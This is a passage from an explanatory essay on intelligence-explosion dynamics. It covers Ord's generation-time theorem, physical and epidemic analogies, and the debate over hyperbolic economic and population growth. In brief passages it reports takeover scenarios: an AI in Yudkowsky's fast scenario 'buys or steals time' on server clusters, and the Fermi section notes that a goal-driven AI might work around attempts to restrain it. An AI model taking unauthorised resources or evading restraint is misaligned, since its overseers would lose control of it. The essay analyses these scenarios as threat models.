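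If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are complete by any date, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never rises above a fixed level, however many rounds take place. If the round times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and *A* passes every finite level before that date.

Neither condition can compensate for the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round times fall as 1/*n*, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, round times fall slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, but the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

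Only the second case has a singularity. In the first case, the times 1/*n* add up to infinity, so *A* is finite at every date despite the enormous gains. In the second, the times 1/*n*^1.01 have a finite sum, but the tiny gains 1/*n* add up to infinity, so *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

If *A* = 1 at the start and the first round takes one year, *A* soon becomes far larger in the case without a singularity than in the case with one. Without a singularity, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then reaches about 10⁶²⁰ in the fourth round, which ends after 2.1 years. With a singularity, *A* takes 100.6 years to become infinite. It is about 70 halfway through that time and only about 460 one year before the end.

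The slow case also becomes physically impossible long before the end. By the halfway point it has gone through nearly 10³⁰ rounds, and by then a round lasts about as long as light takes to cross an atomic nucleus.

### How short can a round get?

In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, so the round times have a finite sum. As Ord recounts, Moravec found that a slower, quadratic speed-up also gives a finite sum. If machines of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years. With a linear speed-up, the times fall only as 1/*n*, and their sum is infinite. The threshold for a finite sum lies just above *n* log *n* log(log *n*) and so on, the same chain of logarithms as in the continuous case.

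Actual loops in AI development are far from this regime. Ord's examples range from redesigning a scaffold, which takes seconds, to replacing today's lithography machines, which takes decades. Improving pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) takes months.

Making more chips can also create a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine raw materials and build chip factories, with the chips used to train better AI systems that design better robots. In discussing time lags, the paper calls an extremely sudden explosion unlikely.

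AI can shorten many of these rounds. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each AI system makes training slightly faster for its successor. This would produce a singularity if it continued forever with large enough improvements. But neither they nor Ord expects the improvements to continue indefinitely, and training time would eventually stop falling.

As a toy example, suppose the first round takes eleven months of research and one month of training, and every round doubles *A*. The AI researchers' speed is proportional to *A*, so the research time halves each round, but the training run always takes a month.

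| Round | Length | Time since the start | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 18.5 months | 4 |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 22.3 months | 8 |
| 5 | 1.7 months | 26.3 months | 32 |
| 8 | 1.1 months | 29.9 months | 256 |
| 12 | 1.0 month | 34.0 months | 4,096 |

Without the training month, the rounds would last 11, 5.5, 2.75 months and so on, and *A* would become infinite after 22 months. With it, *A* is about to reach 8 at that point. The growth rate rises as the research time shrinks, then levels off at one doubling a month. *A* then grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year, compared with a factor of 2 in the first year. This is the fast exponential growth that Ord expects.

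The exponential growth depends on every round bringing the same percentage gain. In the standard model with *r* above 1, a larger AI workforce makes a larger percentage gain in a round of the same length, so growth keeps accelerating. If *p* is 1.5, each round eventually multiplies the logarithm of *A* by about 1.5, so growth is doubly exponential. Ord finds constant percentage gains quite plausible but allows for other patterns. Constant gains would be realistic if extra researchers had little to add during a training run.

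### Does it matter if growth stops anyway?

Ord's theorem describes growth over infinitely many rounds, but real growth will stop well before that. Ord accepts that some ceiling will probably limit *A*, and hopes, but does not prove, that the distinction between singular growth and other accelerating growth is still useful below that ceiling.

The two extreme cases suggest that whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. If both had a ceiling of 1,000, the case without a singularity would reach it in under two years, while the case with one would take a century. With monthly rounds, growth that would have become infinite at twelve months stayed finite, but *A* still passed 1,000 by the seventeenth month. For anyone trying to prepare, the five-month delay matters more than whether the curve would have become infinite.

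Ord also warns that research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept the same shape. If AI simply made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

The distinction is more useful for judging long-range forecasts. A power law fitted to accelerating progress predicts a date when progress becomes infinite, and the forecast can be badly wrong near that date if the rounds have stopped getting shorter. Sandberg's survey quotes a physicist's view that a singularity in a model signals an abrupt change of regime in the real process. The survey also describes a population model by Taagepera in which this happens. At first, population and technology accelerate each other's growth hyperbolically. Once the population is large, adding more people no longer speeds up technology, and if resources have not run out, population growth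 becomes doubly exponential instead of reaching infinity at a finite date.

Ord's paper dates from 28 August 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply so far. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum had no comments that day. Ord calls generation time a neglected parameter, but at least one earlier forum post had raised it. *Why AI may not foom* objected that comparing AI with a nuclear chain reaction reveals little about how quickly an AI might improve itself, and noted how short a generation is in the nuclear case.

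The theorem is hard to dispute, but its application to AI is less certain because laboratories run many loops at once and there may be no clear generations to count. Ord acknowledges this but still suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A long pretraining run limits the pace only if quicker loops cannot make much progress without it. Ord thinks they cannot, but this is a judgement rather than a measured result. If a one-minute loop could keep adding 1% to *A*, growth would be an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 70 minutes.

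## Is an intelligence explosion like a snowball, an avalanche or a chain reaction?

People often compare an intelligence explosion to a snowball, an avalanche or a nuclear chain reaction. In each of these, growth causes further growth, but they grow at very different speeds and stop for different reasons. An epidemic is also a useful comparison, because it spreads by the same arithmetic as a chain reaction and shows more clearly how one can burn out.

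### The snowball

In everyday speech, a snowball effect is any process that keeps growing because of its own results. *The Snowball Effect* (Green, 2014) gives compound interest, cycles of revenge and market bubbles as examples. Compound interest grows exponentially, but a toy calculation shows that a real snowball grows more slowly.

Suppose a ball of mass *m* rolls over an even layer of snow and picks up a strip as wide as itself. A ball's width is proportional to the cube root of its mass, so at speed *v* it gathers snow at the rate

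$$\frac{dm}{dt} = c\,m^{1/3}v,$$

where *c* depends on the depth and density of the snow. At constant speed, this is the power law with a feedback exponent *p* of 1/3. The mass eventually grows as *t*^1.5, and each doubling takes 1.59 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten seconds, the tenth takes almost eleven minutes.

On a steady slope the ball also picks up speed, though less than one might expect, because it has to set each new bit of snow moving. *Comparative kinetics of the snowball respect to other dynamical objects* (Diaz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2008) gives the equation of motion, but assumes a mass curve that levels off rather than deriving one. Combining the equation with the toy pick-up rule instead, and ignoring air drag, gives a steady acceleration, at 23% of the rate for a ball of fixed mass. The width then grows in proportion to time and the mass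 roughly as *t*³, which corresponds to a *p* of 2/3. The tenth doubling of the mass takes eight times as long as the first. Air drag would eventually reduce the mass's growth to *t*².

These figures are probably generous. A perfectly round ball on thin snow touches a strip much narrower than itself, which makes growth slower still.

The snowball image understates the feedback in explosion models. A snowball gathers snow only where it touches the ground, and the snow inside adds weight but doesn't pick up more. By contrast, every copy of an AI researcher running on chips can work at once. In the standard model, AI research would grow like the toy snowball if *λ* were 1 and the returns to research, *r*, were 0.6 for a snowball rolling at constant speed or 0.75 for one on the slope. Both values are below the threshold for an explosion, which requires *r* to be greater than 1.

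The snowball's growth also depends on the hill. Gravity supplies the energy, and growth ends when the ground levels out, the snow runs out or the ball breaks apart. An observer who saw only the growing ball could easily attribute the effect of the slope to the ball itself. This part of the comparison fits AI research fairly well as long as progress relies on investors paying for more chips each year.

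### A loaded slope

An avalanche's energy is stored before it starts. Storms pile snow high on a mountain, sometimes on top of a weak layer. If a skier cracks that layer at one point, the crack can spread and a whole slab can break loose. A slab 50 metres square and half a metre thick weighs about 250 tonnes if a cubic metre of snow weighs 200 kilograms, and an 80-kilogram skier can release it. How much snow comes down depends on the slab and the slope below, and hardly at all on the skier.

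The moving snow then picks up more snow on the way down. In another toy calculation, a front of constant width that removes an even layer gains the same mass with every metre, while one that starts at a point and fans out gains mass as the square of the distance. If the snow accelerates steadily, the mass grows as *t*² in the first case and *t*⁴ in the second. Even *t*⁴ corresponds to a *p* of only 0.75, so an avalanche is sudden but does not grow exponentially. It stops growing when it runs out of loose snow, and friction brings it to rest where the slope flattens.

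In AI research, the equivalent of a loaded slope would be a large store of untapped gains, which AI researchers call an overhang. It might consist of computing power that a company could switch to research, or of better software that existing chips could already run. Yudkowsky's fast scenario starts with both. An AI rewrites its own code, or buys or steals time on clusters of servers, without having to wait for new chip factories. These "immediately accessible improvements" run out in the scenario too, but the explosion continues because the AI is by then capable enough to invent faster ways of making hardware, much as an avalanche continues if it reaches another loaded slope before it stops.

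The supply of idle computing power is limited. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for AI research can increase that share at most fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings, and only once. The other chips are probably not idle, since they may be training models or serving paying customers.

The store of unused software gains looks larger. The algorithms behind the 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2 would presumably have worked on the chips of 2019 if anybody had known them. But finding them took seven years of research and a great many experiments, so the gains came too gradually to resemble an avalanche. They would come all at once only if each discovery made the next one much quicker to find.

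In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes past "cascades", in which a series of different events each led to the next. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Something similar may have separated human brains from those of chimpanzees, with better modelling of other minds leading to language and language to politics. Natural selection did not have to speed up for this to happen, because each improvement brought another within easy reach. Yudkowsky offers the story about brains as a guess, and admits that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

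### Why most slides stay small

In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a model of a sandpile that shows how adding sand slowly and steadily can cause slides of every size. In its usual form, grains drop one at a time onto a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge are removed from the model.

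After a while, about as many grains leave the pile as arrive. Most new grains then cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one sets off a slide across much of the grid. How far a slide spreads depends on how many nearby squares are already close to toppling, not on the grain that started it, so the first few topplings are a poor guide to its final size. The size of the grid limits how large a slide can get. On a grid twice as wide, the average number of topplings per grain is about four times as high.

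The economist Robin Hanson sees the history of technology a bit like this. In a debate with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he describes sets of tools that help to improve one another. Sometimes such a set hits on especially favourable conditions and improves very fast, but these "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

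A real burst of AI progress could likewise run out. But a sandpile is a poor model of the search for improvements, because grains land at random, whereas researchers who find a good idea look for others near it. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives this as a reason why ideas trigger one another more easily than biological adaptations do. A useful idea can also open up new problems to work on, as if a toppling square made the grid larger.

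### Chain reactions and the reproduction number

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The reproduction number is the average number of fissions that one fission causes in the next generation. Physicists call it the effective neutron multiplication factor and write it *k*. One fission leads, on average, to *k*² fissions after two generations and *k*ⁿ after *n*.

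If *k* stays constant above 1, growth is exponential, even in an atomic bomb, where Yudkowsky puts *k* at perhaps 2.3. At that value, one fission grows to 10²⁴, enough to split about 400 grams of uranium, in fewer than 70 extremely short generations. The reaction ends because the heat blows the uranium apart and the neutrons escape. A nuclear chain reaction is the most violent of the three processes, but mathematically it still grows more slowly than a model with a finite-time singularity.

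Below 1, each chain dies out, but it can have a large effect first. A single fission leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

fissions, counting itself. That is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. If AI tools worked this way, they could make human research ten times as productive without the process being able to sustain itself. Progress would fall back once people stopped adding ideas of their own.

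### Fermi's pile

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The "pile" was a stack of graphite and uranium in a sports court under the university's stands. Rods coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held back the reaction. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages, starting at 10:37 in the morning. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off, the first time at a point Fermi had marked on the chart in advance. The pile was still below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction at 11:30, when a safety rod dropped and shut it down.

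The formula predicts this levelling off. Some uranium atoms split spontaneously, steadily starting new chains. When *k* is below 1, the total rate of fission settles at a fixed multiple of the spontaneous rate. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would not level off. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, before Fermi shut down the pile.

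The reproduction number that afternoon was only 1.0006. At 0.9994, the pile would have levelled off at nearly 1,700 times the trickle, so a difference of about a tenth of a percent determined whether growth would stop by itself. Yudkowsky warns that someone who judged the pile only by its past behaviour would have expected 57 layers of bricks to act much like 56.

Generation time mattered just as much. With *k* at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so an average generation in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second. It was that long because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6% according to Yudkowsky, comes out late, when the fragments left by fission decay. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every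 tenth of a second, around 1,200 times as fast. If long training runs slow an AI laboratory's loop in the same way, removing them could greatly speed up growth even if each gain still led to the same number of further gains.

The reproduction number in a nuclear pile is a number of fissions, whereas the similar quantity in the standard model of AI research, *r*, is a number of doublings of efficiency. Suppose it is 1.2 in both cases. After ten rounds, one fission has become about six. If the first round of AI research brings one doubling, the second 1.2 doublings and so on, ten rounds bring 26 doublings, which multiply efficiency by about 65 million. As long as rounds do not get longer, a reproduction number above 1 means exponential growth when it applies to units and super-exponential growth when it applies to doublings.

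Nobody can calculate this number for AI as Fermi did for uranium, because discoveries, as *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out, are not all alike in the way neutrons are. A programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and repeating Newton's steps to calculus would not produce a second calculus twice as powerful. At best, one could average over many different improvements. Yudkowsky also stresses that he uses the pile as a simple starting example, not as an argument by analogy. An AI with a goal might look for a way around attempts to restrain it, whereas uranium does not resist when somebody pushes a rod back in.

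The pile is therefore better as an illustration of a threshold than as evidence that AI research is near one. A reader named Tyrrell made a similar complaint in a comment on the 2008 essay, arguing that Fermi was right because he had a tested theory that gave a precise answer, and that in the debate about AI, Hanson claimed to have the tested theory.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood the pile, but treats this as a reason for more caution. Even nuclear physicists were surprised when the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because a form of lithium that its designers had thought inert took part in the reaction. The supplement also argues that having a limit doesn't make such a process safe, since the speed of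 a bullet has a limit too.

### How an epidemic burns out

An epidemic has a reproduction number too, the average number of people that one infected person infects. Almost everybody is susceptible at the start. As the disease spreads, more contacts are with people who have already had it, so the number falls even if the germ and people's behaviour stay the same. If each case causes two others at first, the number reaches 1 when half the population has caught the disease.

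The epidemic does not stop there, because many people are still infected and each of them infects nearly one more. In the simplest model, with random contacts and lasting immunity, the share *z* that eventually catches the disease satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z},$$

where *R*₀ is the reproduction number at the start. For *R*₀ = 2, *z* is about 80%.

In a toy calculation that starts with one person in a thousand infected, the number of new cases nearly doubles in each of the first few rounds. It peaks in the ninth round, when 15% of the population falls ill, bringing the total who have had the disease to just under half. Another 31% catch it while the epidemic is dying down. The first five rounds alone would look like steady exponential growth, with 94% of the population still uninfected.

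Of all these processes, an epidemic most resembles a research field that uses up its easy discoveries. Each improvement leaves fewer for later rounds, and gains continue for a while after the feedback becomes too weak to sustain itself. The comparison is weakest where it assumes a fixed population. Nobody can count the undiscovered ideas in AI the way epidemiologists can count the people who might catch a disease, and a new method may make more ideas available.

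An epidemic's speed, like the pile's, also depends on the generation time. Influenza and HIV can have similar reproduction numbers, but influenza passes from one person to the next in days, while HIV often takes years.

### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson doubted that such comparisons were the right place to start. In one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he uses a hammer to illustrate that no feature is "deep" for every purpose. Its weight and length matter for driving in nails, while its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall as decoration. Hanson calls such a choice of features an abstraction, and thinks analogies go wrong when their abstractions offer too little insight for the question at hand. For a sudden increase in growth, he would rather use the abstractions of economists who study growth and innovation, because many researchers have tested them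 on real cases.

Hanson's own test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a small group with a head start could set off an explosion, this team seemed likely to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

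He also expected gains to spread, because competitors copy what leaks out and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. He thought this was why farming and industry had left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions had.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He accepted Hanson's list of factors that determine how far one competitor gets ahead, and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this speed helped explain why human brains took over the world but Engelbart, the mouse's inventor, did not.

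Yudkowsky gave a more general answer in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), where he asked where Hanson's categories come from. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have, or because one knows what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. Only the second kind of reasoning works for something that has never happened before, provided its parts are familiar. Yudkowsky argued that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category almost assumes the conclusion. Hanson replied that economists had refined these ideas over decades by trying them out on other systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge.

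Hanson restated the case in a later essay, *Foom Debate, Again*. Over the past few million years, dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, but overall growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson argues that one more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, is therefore unlikely to cause another jump unless there is a special reason to think it will. He calls this a useful but weak starting point. Three events are very few, and they can't show what happens when research produces the researchers.

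Later work has mostly adopted Hanson's method, since the standard model comes from growth economics. But that model allows the explosion Hanson thought unlikely if *r* is high enough. Tested abstractions have reduced much of the argument to a question about the value of *r*, which people can try to measure, but they have not settled it.

The spread of gains between laboratories affects who gets ahead more than whether the whole field accelerates. Suppose each gain at one laboratory causes, on average, 0.6 further gains there and 0.5 at its rivals. No laboratory could sustain the process alone, but the group could, because each gain would cause 1.1 further gains in total. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research and reaches the same conclusion for networks of laboratories. Leaks of the kind Hanson describes would make it harder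 for one small AI project to take over the world, but they could also contribute to an industry-wide explosion.

### What each comparison gets right and wrong

The growth laws for the snowball and the avalanche come from the toy calculations above.

| Comparison | Growth | What ends it | What fits AI research | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | About *t*^1.5 to *t*³, slower than exponential | Level ground, no more snow, or the ball breaks | Past gains help to gather new ones, and outside inputs drive the process | Only the surface gathers snow, whereas every copy of an AI can work |
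| Avalanche | Sudden release, then about *t*² to *t*⁴ | Loose snow runs out and the slope flattens | A small trigger can release a large store of unused gains | The store is already in place, whereas researchers have to find each gain |
| Sandpile | Slides of all sizes, most of them small | No neighbouring square is ready to topple; the grid caps the largest slide | Many bursts of progress run out, and their beginnings look alike | Grains fall at random, and slides never enlarge the grid |
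| Nuclear chain reaction | Exponential while *k* stays constant above 1 | Control rods in a reactor; in a bomb, the uranium flies apart | There is a threshold, and generation time sets the pace | Fissions are all alike and discoveries are not; *k* does not rise with the level reached |
| Epidemic | Nearly exponential at first, then S-shaped | Too few susceptible people remain | Success uses up the easy gains, so feedback weakens | The population is fixed and countable, whereas new methods can open up new ideas |

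## Has anything real grown faster than exponentially, and what stopped it?

World population grew faster than exponentially for centuries. Its percentage growth rate kept rising until 1968, along a curve that would have reached infinity in November 2026. The growth rate then fell, although food had not run out.

### A date for infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with the formula

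$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the year. The bracket reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way in the date. This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent *p* of about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

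The three engineers chose this kind of curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster as a result. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population down, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. They also calculated that Napoleon, using the population estimates of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

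The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | about 470 | 8.3 |

The actual population was still ahead of the curve as late as 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But growth had been slowing since 1968, when it peaked at 2.1% a year. The rate given by the formula was only 1.7% that year, but it rose to 2.1% by 1980 and about 3% by 1994. The extra growth of the 1960s kept the population above the curve for a quarter of a century after the peak, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the slowdown.

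Population growth in 2026 is down to 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, a level the formula predicted for around the end of 2008.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. As Sandberg sets out the model, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *L*:

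$$Y = Y_0(AL)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{Y}{L} = \bar{y}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = BLA.$$

In the first equation, *α* lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of workers less than doubles the food, as one would expect on a fixed amount of land. The second equation keeps income per person at subsistence level, because any surplus goes into raising more children. The third makes technology's growth rate proportional to the number of people who might have an idea. Combining them gives

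$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{B(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}L^2,$$

which is the power law with *p* = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster's group had found.

Kremer also tested the mechanism on regions that had lost contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If population drives invention, the regions with room for the most people should have been the most advanced when European ships reconnected them from about 1500. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, which had farming and cities, and the Americas were ahead of Australia and then Tasmania, where people hunted and gathered. But these are very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it doesn't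 show that growth was hyperbolic.

Kremer's third equation assumes that ideas never get harder to find. A toy extension relaxes this by multiplying the right-hand side by *A*^(−*β*), as in Jones's model. If doubling technology multiplies the population by 2^*γ*, then

$$p = 1 + \gamma - \beta,$$

and growth accelerates only if *γ* is larger than *β*. In Kremer's model, *γ* is (1 − *α*)/*α*, which equals 2 if *α* is a third. Hungry populations could therefore keep accelerating even while ideas became considerably harder to find, as long as each improvement in farming fed enough new people.

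### A curve for world output

World output is another measure of how far the loop had got. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that from the year 1 to 1973, output grew roughly as the square of population, because output per person was rising too. If population has a *p* of 2, output proportional to its square has a *p* of 1.5.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a similar exponent, about 1.55, with a more careful method. He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first estimate, $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, is four million people multiplied by $400 a year each. Earlier curves treated history as a smooth line with errors scattered around it. Roodman's model adds random shocks to growth itself, so a plague or a lucky invention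 affects everything that comes later.

After fitting the model, Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The model fit well, with actual history staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite future merely possible, but in the model, from 2019 onwards, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In a later version of the paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), the median is still 2047.

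Roodman doesn't take this as a forecast that output will become infinite, and his checks show where the model goes wrong. He fitted the model only to data before a given date, then compared the next observation with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, which suggests that industrialisation broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low compared with the simulations. According to a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but by only about 3.5% three doublings later. By a toy calculation, a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and a singularity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019.

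### Hanson's phases

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponential phases. After each of the three jumps he identifies, the economy grew at a fairly steady rate until the next, relatively short transition. This makes growth since 1990 look less odd, because growth need not speed up within a phase.

Even if growth comes in distinct phases, the next phase could be much faster. An article excerpted in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* uses Hanson's figures to say that the world economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War. If the farming economy doubled every thousand years, which is within the usual range of estimates, another jump of the same proportion would cut the doubling time to about twelve weeks. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman recounts that Hanson's own extrapolation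 in 2000 gave a doubling time of days or weeks. Roodman adds that Hanson could have extrapolated further. The jump after that could follow within days and bring doublings that take seconds, so a series of ever faster phases also ends in something like a singularity.

The two accounts differ in how much warning there would be. Hyperbolic growth speeds up visibly for decades before it becomes extreme. If growth instead comes in phases, ordinary growth could continue until shortly before the next jump, and forecasters would have to guess its timing from two or three earlier ones.

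### Can the early data tell them apart?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the sources of the historical data and concludes that there is very little evidence for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeologists have better-founded series, some of which estimate regional populations from radiocarbon dates, but these are at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a single transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend that began long before.

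A toy calculation shows how sensitive the early trend is to population estimates. If the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 200 million in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, the average doubling time fell from about 1,800 years in the first period to 1,300 in the second, so growth accelerated. If the population in the year 1 was instead 300 million, a difference historians cannot rule out, the doubling time rose from about 1,600 years to 2,600, so growth slowed.

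Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But he thought dropping them weakens both sides' arguments, since slow growth in that period was a main argument against continuous acceleration. The remaining data, from after 1500, is fairly reliable, shows clear acceleration and fits badly with three exponentials. He also pointed out that a model with three separate phases has more adjustable numbers than a model of one accelerating process, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

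Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano but objected to how Garfinkel had framed the test. Garfinkel had mainly asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which corresponds to *p* = 2. Any *p* above 1 gives a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was well below 2. Still, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought that all of them might be in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to continuous acceleration.

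Super-exponential growth between 1500 and 1968 is hard to deny on any of these readings. The evidence that one unchanging law covers the last twelve thousand years is much weaker, and so is the evidence for the dates people derive from that law.

### The link that broke

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to extra people. For most of history, it did, and living standards hardly improved. In the last century or so, families in most of the world began to have fewer children as they became richer, and the gains from new technology went into higher incomes instead. Kremer had adjusted his model for this change, according to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In the toy extension above, *γ* falls to zero when better technology no longer adds people, so *p* becomes 1 − *β* and growth fades, as in Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers.

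Von Foerster's group saw that something like this would have to happen. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children, and expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve. No such mechanism exists, but the world average in 2026 is 2.23 children per woman, according to UN estimates reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). The average is 1.47 in the more developed countries and 2.34 in the rest, with South Korea at 0.76 and Chad at 5.84. South Korea and Chad differ in more than income, and researchers still argue about why fertility falls. But a shortage of food cannot be the main reason, since birth rates are lowest where people have the most to eat.

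Economic growth did not fall as sharply as population growth because output still pays for machines, education and research, even if more output no longer leads to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that ordinary growth theory and the fall in birth rates together explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years and why income per person then grew steadily for about 150 years in the leading economies. On this view, growth should become steady once a growing economy stops producing additional inventors.

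Even with high birth rates, population growth could not have stayed hyperbolic. Suppose every woman had eight children, all of them survived, and a generation took 25 years. The population would then quadruple each generation, growing by about 5.5% a year. Von Foerster's formula implies faster growth than this from 2009 onwards. Ord's minimum round length applies here because children take a long time to grow up, however good the technology is.

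### The flask

Bacteria in a closed flask keep doubling until they run out of nutrient. If a culture doubles every half hour and the flask holds enough nutrient for a thousandfold increase, the nutrient runs out after about five hours, and the bacteria use half of it in the last half hour. Twice as much nutrient would keep the growth going for only another half hour.

In a cell culture, the feedback loop keeps working until an input runs out. Measuring the nutrient at the start would be enough to predict the final number of cells fairly well, and adding more nutrient would restart growth. The same method would have failed for people. An estimate of how many people the Earth can feed is little help in predicting the size of a population that levels off because parents want small families, and more food would not persuade them to have larger ones.

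Human economic growth could still have ended in collapse as resources ran out. Roodman ran one simulation in which a growing economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight replenishes them. Output explodes, then collapses as resources plunge. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and notes that the model leaves out people's ability to change course when they see trouble coming.

### Do AI workers repair the loop?

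*1960* (Alexander, 2019), a blog post about von Foerster's curve, argues that falling population growth cancelled the singularity, and that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not fully make up for it because they were a poor way of turning money into researchers. It suggests that AI might be a better way. If a company can buy chips and run a competent AI researcher on them, output again produces researchers, or AI that does their work, and they produce new ideas.

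The economics supports this as a conditional claim. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson considers Jones-style models the most plausible and notes that they allow super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people. Such models are therefore consistent with both the lack of acceleration since 1880 and an explosion after AI takes over research. In the toy notation, AI raises *γ* from zero to 1 even without new chips, because the number of AI workers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Buying more chips with the proceeds would raise *γ* further.

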